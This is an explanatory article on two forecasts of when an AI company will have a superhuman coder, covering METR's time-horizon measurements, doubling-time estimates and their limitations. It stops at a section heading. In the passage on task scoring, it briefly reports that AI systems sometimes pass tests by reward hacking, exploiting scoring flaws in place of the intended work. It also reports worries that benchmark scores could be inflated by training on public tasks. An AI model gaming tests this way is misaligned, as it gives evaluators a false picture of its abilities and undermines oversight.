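# Forecasting superhuman coding and AI research automation: the time-horizon-extension and benchmarks-and-gaps models

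## What the two models try to predict

The time-horizon-extension model and the benchmarks-and-gaps model both forecast when an AI company will have a system that can do all the programming for the company's research. AI companies employ engineers to write, run and debug the experiments used to improve their systems. If software did that work cheaply and quickly, the systems would probably improve faster, and the improved systems could speed up the research again. Many forecasts of AI progress therefore depend on when programming becomes fully automatic.

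Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch present both models in *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Lifland is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Jurkovic was at Harvard and was a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Both models use METR's measurements. FutureSearch's forecasters made their estimates independently, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*.

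The forecast appeared in April 2025 as background research for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the story, a fictional company has its superhuman coder in March 2027. The models did not generate that date. Lifland explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the team did the forecast late in the project, when moving the story's dates would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and that it served mainly to lay out their reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

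### The superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. Speed here means how quickly the system finishes a task, regardless of how fast it writes or "thinks". Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system, or agents, as it has human research engineers. The agents must also be able to handle tasks in any field in which the company's researchers have expertise. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because they expect AI companies to use roughly that share of their computing power to automate research by the time a superhuman coder exists.

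To reach the milestone, a company with 400 research engineers would need to be able to run 12,000 agents, each taking one hour to do a job that takes its best engineer 30. On a simple count, that is the labour of 360,000 copies of the best engineer, or 900 for each engineer the company employs. An AI system that only matched the best engineer, at the same cost and speed, would fall far short, so both models include a separate step for cost and speed. The milestone is reached when the company has the system internally, even if it never releases it to customers.

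What the definition leaves out is the choice of what to research. A superhuman coder could build, run and debug a test of a new training method, but people might still decide whether the method deserved a test. Forecasters call skill at such decisions research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, though they do not require it. (The companion forecast that Lifland wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo works with the 25th percentile, so this is a loose guess.)

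Coding is also harder to separate from research than it looks. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch pointed out that even a narrow task, such as making one piece of code faster, involves deciding which approach to try first and how to divide the work among a team of agents. A superhuman coder needs the judgement to make such decisions. The AI Futures Project later switched to a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

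### Why the authors start with coding

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue that this milestone would mark the start of much faster progress. They divide research on AI software into selecting experiments and implementing them. They expect AI systems to master implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running.

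A superhuman coder is estimated to make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and plan the next step. Simple arithmetic would give an overall speedup of less than 5. If writing code takes up half of a project's time, for example, instant code would only double the project's speed.

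Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a larger speedup because they expect companies to reorganise around easy coding. They guess that research would go 1.5 to 3 times faster if a company used all its chips on its most valuable project for a while, which it could do because the team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code. Smaller experiments might add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and so might catching bugs before and during a run. More elaborate experiments might add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland also include a possible penalty, a factor of 0.8 to 1, because identical agents share the same blind spots. The factors combine to about 5.8, which they lower to 5.

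This 5 is an AI R&D progress multiplier, meaning that in one week with the AI system, a company improves its algorithms as much as it would in five weeks without it. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips. The authors acknowledge that every factor in the calculation is a guess, and the scenario itself uses 4. In the scenario, a multiplier of 4 or 5 is enough to start a feedback loop. Faster research produces a system that is also better than any human at choosing experiments, which speeds up research further. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the authors' median date for a system far better than the best humans at every cognitive task is April 2028, with an 80% range that runs past 2100.

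FutureSearch was less sure that research would speed up so much. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) objected that real experiments can take weeks, months or years to yield results, and that the scenario might underestimate this delay. Their objection mostly concerns what happens after the milestone, but it also matters for the milestone's date, because both models assume that weaker AI systems speed up research before then.

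### The terms the forecast uses

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper coauthored by Jurkovic, introduced the measure. The shortest tasks in the paper take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that simulates trades takes eight hours. A system with a one-hour horizon can handle tasks about as long as the conversion script. The hour refers to the time a person needs, and the system itself may take far less or far more.

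Each time horizon is defined for a particular success rate. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, which would put o3's at roughly 20 to 30 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic use the 80% horizon.

The doubling time is how long the best available horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in 21 months. Lifland and Jurkovic count months and years of horizon as working time, so a one-month task is 160 hours of work.

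A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and it saturates when AI systems score so high that it can hardly measure further improvement. RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, has no obvious maximum score, so the authors chose an average score of 1.5 as the saturation level, which would beat roughly 95% of the human attempts. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI system of early 2025 scored about 0.6.

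Most of the other inputs are judgements, which the forecasters enter as 80% intervals. They think there is a 10% chance that the true value is below the interval and a 10% chance that it is above. For example, they give an interval of a quarter of a month to six months for how far companies' internal systems will be ahead of their public ones when a superhuman coder arrives.

The forecasters mostly use a lognormal distribution to assign probabilities inside and outside such a range. This is a bell curve on a scale where equal distances stand for equal ratios, and its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. Lifland's range for the time AI systems will need to learn to handle large codebases is 0.5 to 18 months, so the median is √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months. Both ends differ from the median by a factor of six, but the upper end is much further away in months, which raises the average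 to about 8 months (calculated from the stated range). Long delays therefore have a large effect on these forecasts, and they are why the most likely year can come well before the median year.

Finally, the models use simulation by repeated random sampling. In each run, the computer draws a new value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the resulting date. Suppose only two delays remain, with medians of 3 and 6 months. One run might draw 2 and 20, for a total of 22 months, and the next might draw 5 and 4, for a total of 9. After thousands of runs, the median forecast is the date by which half of them have reached the milestone. With lognormal delays, the median total is longer than the 9 months found by adding the two medians, because an unlucky draw adds more months than a lucky one removes. When Lifland revised the models in May 2025, he used 5,000 runs for each variant.

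### Two chains of steps

The time-horizon-extension model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at 80% success. The forecaster estimates the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks, which determines how many doublings remain. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives a first estimate of the wait, adjusted for some probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and a smaller probability that each takes 10% more. The forecaster then adds months for making the system fast and cheap enough, shortens the wait to account for AI help with research, and subtracts the time by which internal systems lead public ones.

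The benchmarks-and-gaps model first estimates when AI systems will saturate RE-Bench, using an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores. A system at that level can do well-specified eight-hour tasks with automatic feedback, but real engineering requires more. The forecasters therefore estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each remaining gap represents. AI systems must learn to do longer tasks, change large codebases, work without ready-made tests, handle several connected projects and master the methods of a particular company. They must also become fast and cheap enough, and a final gap covers anything the forecasters have overlooked. The simulation converts the sum of these gaps into calendar time, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way, and again subtracts the internal lead.

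| Step | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15-minute horizon in early 2025 | Date of RE-Bench saturation |
| Longer tasks | Doublings up to the required horizon | Doublings up to tasks of about a month, as the first gap |
| Difference between test tasks and real work | Raises the required horizon | Separate gaps, in months |
| Cost and speed (Lifland's median) | 4 months | 6.9 months |
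| AI help with research | Shortens the wait | Shortens the wait |
| Lead of internal systems | Subtracted, 0.25 to 6 months | Subtracted, 0.25 to 6 months |

The two models use the same estimate of METR's doubling time and the same probabilities that it will shrink or grow. One model's 4 months for cost and speed come from the other's 6.9 months, cut by roughly half because AI systems were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. If METR's trend is misleading, both forecasts are affected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

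The main difference between the models is in the third row. Lifland thinks a six-month horizon would be enough if the tasks were real work and the times were based on the best engineers. For METR's tasks, he raises the requirement to ten years, largely to account for what those tasks leave out. The benchmarks-and-gaps model lets him estimate most of these missing pieces separately, so he gives it significantly more weight. FutureSearch forecast with only the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

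### What both models take for granted

Both models assume no large-scale catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a severe solar flare. They also assume that governments do not slow AI development, that companies do not choose to slow down, and that nothing seriously disrupts the supply chain. Neither model assumes endless growth in investment, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model halves the growth of computing power from 2029.

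The dates are therefore conditional, and the forecasters also published "all-things-considered" estimates that allow for what the models exclude. This added about a year to FutureSearch's forecast. Schwarz's main reasons were that governments might intervene, geopolitical trouble might break out, and leading companies might suffer setbacks or not make superhuman coders their first priority. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they thought unavoidable with so little evidence to extrapolate from.

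On these assumptions, the April 2025 time-horizon-extension model gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

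## How task time horizons are measured, and the limits of the measurement

Both models start from METR's measurements of the time horizon in early 2025, which was 15 minutes, and of how long horizons take to double. An error in the horizon affects the forecasts less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon were half the measured one, reaching a given horizon would take one more doubling, or three to seven months at the rates METR has found. But if horizons doubled every seven months rather than every four, ten doublings would take 70 months rather than 40.

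### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks for the original measurements. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are RE-Bench tasks of eight hours each.

People whom METR calls baseliners did most of the tasks first. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. METR's researchers had to estimate the length of 21 of the HCAST tasks.

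Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks give a graded score, so METR chose a pass mark for them. On RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gave each task in a large family less weight, so that a family of nine counted as much as three unrelated tasks.

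The next step is to fit a curve to each system's results. The curve gives the probability p that the system completes a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the system's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both to the system's passes and fails.

If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the odds of success are 60 divided by the length of the task in minutes. A 60-minute task has odds of one to one, or 50%, and a 15-minute task has odds of four to one, or 80%. The 50% and 80% horizons are therefore 60 and 15 minutes, which is about what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the same curve, the system would complete a four-hour task 20% of the time. If β were 2, the curve would be steeper, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes while the 50% horizon stayed at 60. For any success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

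Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the systems' release dates and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days) and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, an increase of about 3,300-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, in a little over six years. By extending the line, Kwa and colleagues projected that the 50% horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

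In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors warned against reading a horizon as the time an AI system can work on its own, and thought that many readers overstated how precise the measurements were (METR, 2026).

### The measured horizons

In January 2026, METR replaced the original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had only a small effect on the results.

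| AI system | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks (confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min (32–106) | 15 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min (74–201) | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min (117–480) | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h |
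| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's results on the original tasks, where the 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes for o3 to 25 minutes for GPT-5. The value for Mythos comes from a chart that Ramez Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay critical of such charts.

The table also shows how much a horizon depends on the version of the test. METR estimated o3's horizon at 110 minutes in its paper, 94 minutes in its later figures for the original suite, and 121 minutes on the larger suite. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55% when METR switched from the original suite to the larger one.

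All the values for the 228 tasks, through Claude Opus 4.5, predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the horizon. For weak systems, the error tended to make the horizon too short. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

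The value for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction. METR publishes new measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

### Why the doubling times differ

METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to about seven, depending on which systems and which tasks they include.

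| Systems released | Original 170 tasks | Larger suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old values for the earliest systems |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time falls as you read down either column because horizons grew faster in the later years. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend line. Growth could have moved to a faster but steady rate around 2024, or each doubling could be taking less time than the last. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

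The differences between the columns come mostly from the tasks. On the larger suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The March correction makes the line less steep, but it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few percent, because it amounts to a third of a doubling out of the seven or eight that this rate implies for 2024 and 2025.

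The choice of rate matters a great deal for extrapolation. From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away. At 89 days per doubling, AI systems would get there in early 2027. At 131 days the date would be mid-2027, and at 207 days it would be spring 2028. (These are simple calculations from METR's numbers, and they are for 50% success on METR's tasks.)

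### The people who set the times

The baseliners were skilled but new to the code they worked on. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the code's maintainers on a small set of changes that METR needed to make to its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

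A one-hour horizon might therefore correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the code well, as many of an AI company's engineers do. If this difference stays constant, it lowers every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 10 months at the fastest of METR's rates and 23 months at the slowest. The difference is one reason to require a longer horizon on METR's tasks than on real work, as Lifland does.

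METR calculates the lengths of HCAST and RE-Bench tasks from successful human attempts alone, but only 286 of the 558 attempts succeeded. Some of the people who failed would presumably have needed much longer, so the recorded lengths are probably too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raised time horizons by 28 to 47%.

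The same analysis examined what would happen if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as people differ from one another. Horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues expect this stability because, if the tasks of a given length happen to be unusually hard, all the systems get lower horizons and the slope of the line changes little.

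ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for one bias that could change the doubling time. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than METR estimated.

### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best systems' horizons fell that year. It objected to drawing conclusions from so few tasks about the arrival of general AI, or about which company or country was ahead. It also warned that the tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

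A co-author of the METR paper answered a similar complaint in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, conceding that the time horizon uses data inefficiently. METR wanted an interpretable measure, and it made roughly the smallest number of tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That is a fair defence of the six-year trend, but it gives little support to comparisons between systems released a few months apart. On the larger suite, the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still overlap across most of their width.

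The larger suite has more long tasks, but METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimates the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of times from individual human attempts are within a factor of three.

Random errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task can be at the top of the list either because it is long or because someone overestimated it. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

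A few tasks can substantially change a system's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. For most systems, leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, training a small chat model, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

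This looks like what *How to game the METR plot* warned about, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. RE-Bench tasks involve making something faster or better, and Claude Opus 4.6 is generally good at such optimisation, which could explain its scores. METR considers the scores legitimate and attributes the change to the small number of tasks.

If four or five tasks can move a horizon by 40%, a decision about how to score those tasks can too. AI systems sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. An evaluator can count such a run as a pass or a fail, or drop the task. This choice affects a system's horizon more when more of its successes on the longest tasks come from reward hacking. When METR revised its suite, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to reward-hack,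 among others.

The scale may also be uneven. Each doubling of task length counts as one step, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4, which makes sense only if each step is about equally hard for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that the time humans take is a good guide to difficulty overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling within that range may therefore not represent the same gain in ability as a doubling elsewhere.

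Horizons crossed most of that range between 2023 and early 2025, rising from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the pace of improvement in those years is harder to judge. Growth since then has been above the kink. In the roughly one year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 1 hour to 12, doubling about every 100 days. Even with the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, each doubling took about four months. So although there is good reason to doubt any single horizon, the finding that horizons have recently doubled much faster than every seven months is more reliable.

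### The distance between 50% and 80%

The 80% horizon, which Lifland and Jurkovic use, is harder to measure than the 50% horizon because it depends on the steepness of the curve as well as its midpoint.

For GPT-5, the 50% horizon on the original tasks was about five and a half times the 80% horizon, within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was more than ten. The fitted curve accounts for part of this increase, so the higher ratio doesn't by itself show that the newer system had become much more capable without becoming much more reliable.

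The formula assumes that a strong system almost never fails a very short task. Real systems occasionally do, and a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, which reduced the ratio between the two to about four.

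METR tried several other curves, including ones that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Reasonable choices of curve lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In METR's tests, the curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting gave every system the same steepness, so much of the apparent variation in steepness between systems is probably noise. A starting horizon that is too low by a factor of two would make the time-horizon-extension model's forecast only one doubling too late.

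Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI systems may succeed less often at longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount. On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32), and a system with a one-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

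The measured gap of four to six times is wider than Ord's model implies, but his calculation still shows why neither horizon can substitute for a horizon at near-perfect reliability. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates such as 95% with any confidence.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and all of them can be scored automatically. Ord points out that reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. He also notes that in some other areas, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. AI systems fail at some spatial and simple physics puzzles that people solve quickly, and they can do in moments some things that would take a person an extremely long time.

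Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, to check whether the trend was peculiar to their own tasks. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but they doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's tasks. Part of the difference may come from the human times for SWE-bench Verified, which are people's estimates of how long a problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. If they underestimated easy problems more than hard ones, the range of task lengths would look too wide and horizons would appear to grow too fast.

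Kwa and colleagues concluded that horizons can differ by a large factor between kinds of work, so any statement that AI systems have "a 12-hour horizon" should specify "on METR's tasks".

Evidence from AI companies has begun to show how large the difference is for AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

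By these numbers, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was a little under three hours in October. METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had several months earlier. METR's figure is more than five times as long, and the gap would probably be larger for systems of the same date. Some of this gap is expected, given the difference between contractors and people who know the code.

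At 80% success, Naam finds a much wider gap. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He says that horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But those METR-scale horizons were extrapolated from the systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. It is more certain that the gap is large, because 16 minutes is far below even the hour or so that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6.

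Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than METR's trend, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's success rates suggest faster progress on longer tasks than he describes. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of the tasks they could do at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Both comparisons are uncertain because the kinds of work that researchers hand to agents may have changed over that time.

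METR has been trying to extend its tests to measure more capable models. Its February 2026 progress report described the suite of 228 tasks as nearly saturated, only a month after METR (2026) had finished enlarging it. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

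METR's update to its time horizon plot adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems did less well on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work, its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

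## The time-horizon-extension model: counting the doublings to a superhuman coder

The time-horizon-extension model relies on METR's trend despite these limits, and allows for them mainly by setting a distant target. It is based on the idea that the AI systems of early 2025 mainly lacked the ability to complete long tasks. Lifland told AXRP that when work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo felt that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. If that is the main gap, a forecaster can work out how much longer the tasks AI systems can complete must get, and how fast they are getting longer.

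### The inputs

| Input | Median | 80% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | none | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Judgement, from METR's long-run and recent rates |
| Required 80% horizon (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Judgement |
| Required 80% horizon (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years | Judgement |
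| Extra time for cost and speed | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Lead of internal over public systems | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Judgement |

Only the 15 minutes is a direct measurement. In working time, Lifland's 10 years are 20,000 hours and Jurkovic's 1.5 months are 240.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months. They weighed METR's long-run figure of seven months against two shorter ones, 3.5 months from the few systems since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They considered the long-run figure the most robust and the shorter ones more up to date. Their interval runs from the SWE-bench figure to a doubling time longer than all three. A lognormal distribution with those ends has a median of 4.7 months, so doubling in the simulation is slightly slower than the 4.5-month estimate suggests.

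The short allowance for cost and speed is based on METR's data. AI systems were about 30 times cheaper than a person on the median task, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. They were also roughly 5 times faster. The model subtracts the internal lead because METR's trend describes public systems.

### The date if every doubling takes 4.5 months

With steady doubling, the calculation fits on one line:

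months to wait = T × log₂(H / h) + c − g

T is the doubling time, H is the required horizon, h is the starting horizon, c is the allowance for cost and speed, and g is the internal lead.

| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon | 20,000 hours | 240 hours |
| Required horizon divided by 15 minutes | 80,000 | 960 |
| Doublings | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Months at 4.5 per doubling | 73 | 45 |
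| Months after adding 4 and subtracting 1.2 | 76 | 47 |
| Date, counted from March 2025 | July 2031 | February 2029 |

On this path, the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours in January 2027 and 256 hours, a little above Jurkovic's requirement, in December 2028. It takes more than two further years to reach Lifland's requirement.

These dates assume a constant doubling time and no speed-up from AI help with research. Lifland gave steady doubling a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 50%. In the full simulation of April 2025, Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. That median is nearly four years earlier than July 2031, the date he would get by extending METR's trend at 4.5 months per doubling. Extending the trend at that rate doesn't give Jurkovic's 2027 date either, because steady doubling would meet his requirement that year only if the doubling time were near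 the bottom of its interval.

The doubling time affects Lifland's date more than the required horizon does, even though the upper end of his interval for the horizon is 14,400 times the lower end. With the other inputs at their medians, raising the required horizon from the lower end to the upper end shifts the date from late 2028 to early 2034. Raising the doubling time from 2.5 to 9 months shifts it from late 2028 to August 2037.

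Each factor of ten in the required horizon adds 3.3 doublings. Those doublings take 15 months if each one takes 4.5 months, 8 months if each takes 2.5, and 30 months if each takes 9.

### Why Lifland needs ten years and Jurkovic six weeks

Lifland's starting estimate is six months of real work, as timed by the best engineers, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He reasoned that an AI system that fairly consistently completed six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and he thought a time horizon under a week was highly unlikely to be enough.

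He converted this to ten years on METR's tasks, mainly to account for what those tasks leave out. He guessed that the most important omission was poor feedback, meaning that an engineer often has no ready-made test to show whether the work is good.

Lifland also took into account that the baseliners weren't always experts in the task's subject and were new to the code. He expected their unfamiliarity with the code to matter less on long tasks, because someone with six months to finish a project has time to learn the code. An opposing consideration was that METR scores some tasks more harshly than real work would be judged, which makes them harder than their real equivalents.

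The conversion multiplies the requirement by 20, which adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months. Without it, Lifland's steady-doubling date would be late 2029. The conversion also widens his interval from a factor of about 25 on each side of the median to a factor of 120. He admitted that 1,200 years sounds high, but thought there could plausibly be very big gaps between METR's tasks and the real world.

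Later evidence supports a large correction. The comparisons with OpenAI's own research tasks suggested a factor of more than 5 at 50% success, and Naam's rougher estimate was 33 at 80% success. Lifland's factor of 20 lies between the two, but both comparisons used tasks that take minutes or hours, and nobody has made one for tasks that take months.

Jurkovic's requirement is lower by a factor of 83, which makes his date 29 months earlier. He argued that the baseliners themselves have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored as AI systems are, so an AI system with a 90-minute horizon might already outperform people at many coding tasks. He considered ten years a sensible upper bound on the length of task an AI system would need to handle. He thought AI systems with a one-month horizon on METR's current scale could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input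 from colleagues.

The baseliners' 90 minutes show that METR's test is hard for people too. But outperforming contractors on unfamiliar, self-contained tasks is much easier than replacing engineers who know a company's code. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of more than two hours in 2025, and OpenAI's agents were still failing most four-to-eight-hour research tasks in late 2026. A one-month horizon, as Jurkovic describes it, would also be a weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, because it means automating "large parts" of research with some human help, while a superhuman coder has to handle all the coding. On this evidence, Lifland's requirement is easier to defend than Jurkovic's, although the exact figure of ten years is a guess.

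A reader argues in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that an AI with a time horizon of ten years at 80% success would already be superhuman. The reader reasons that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so nobody could finish a longer task alone. The argument is reasonable if these are years of real work, but Lifland thinks ten years on METR's tasks correspond to only six months of real work. A company's programmers can also work together on projects that would take one person longer than a career.

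METR's current tasks are too short to check either requirement. The longest takes 30 hours, while Jurkovic's requirement is 240 hours, eight times as long, and Lifland's is 20,000 hours, nearly 700 times as long. Having several engineers each spend ten years on the same test task is impractical, so the length of such a task can only be estimated.

### One number for every difference

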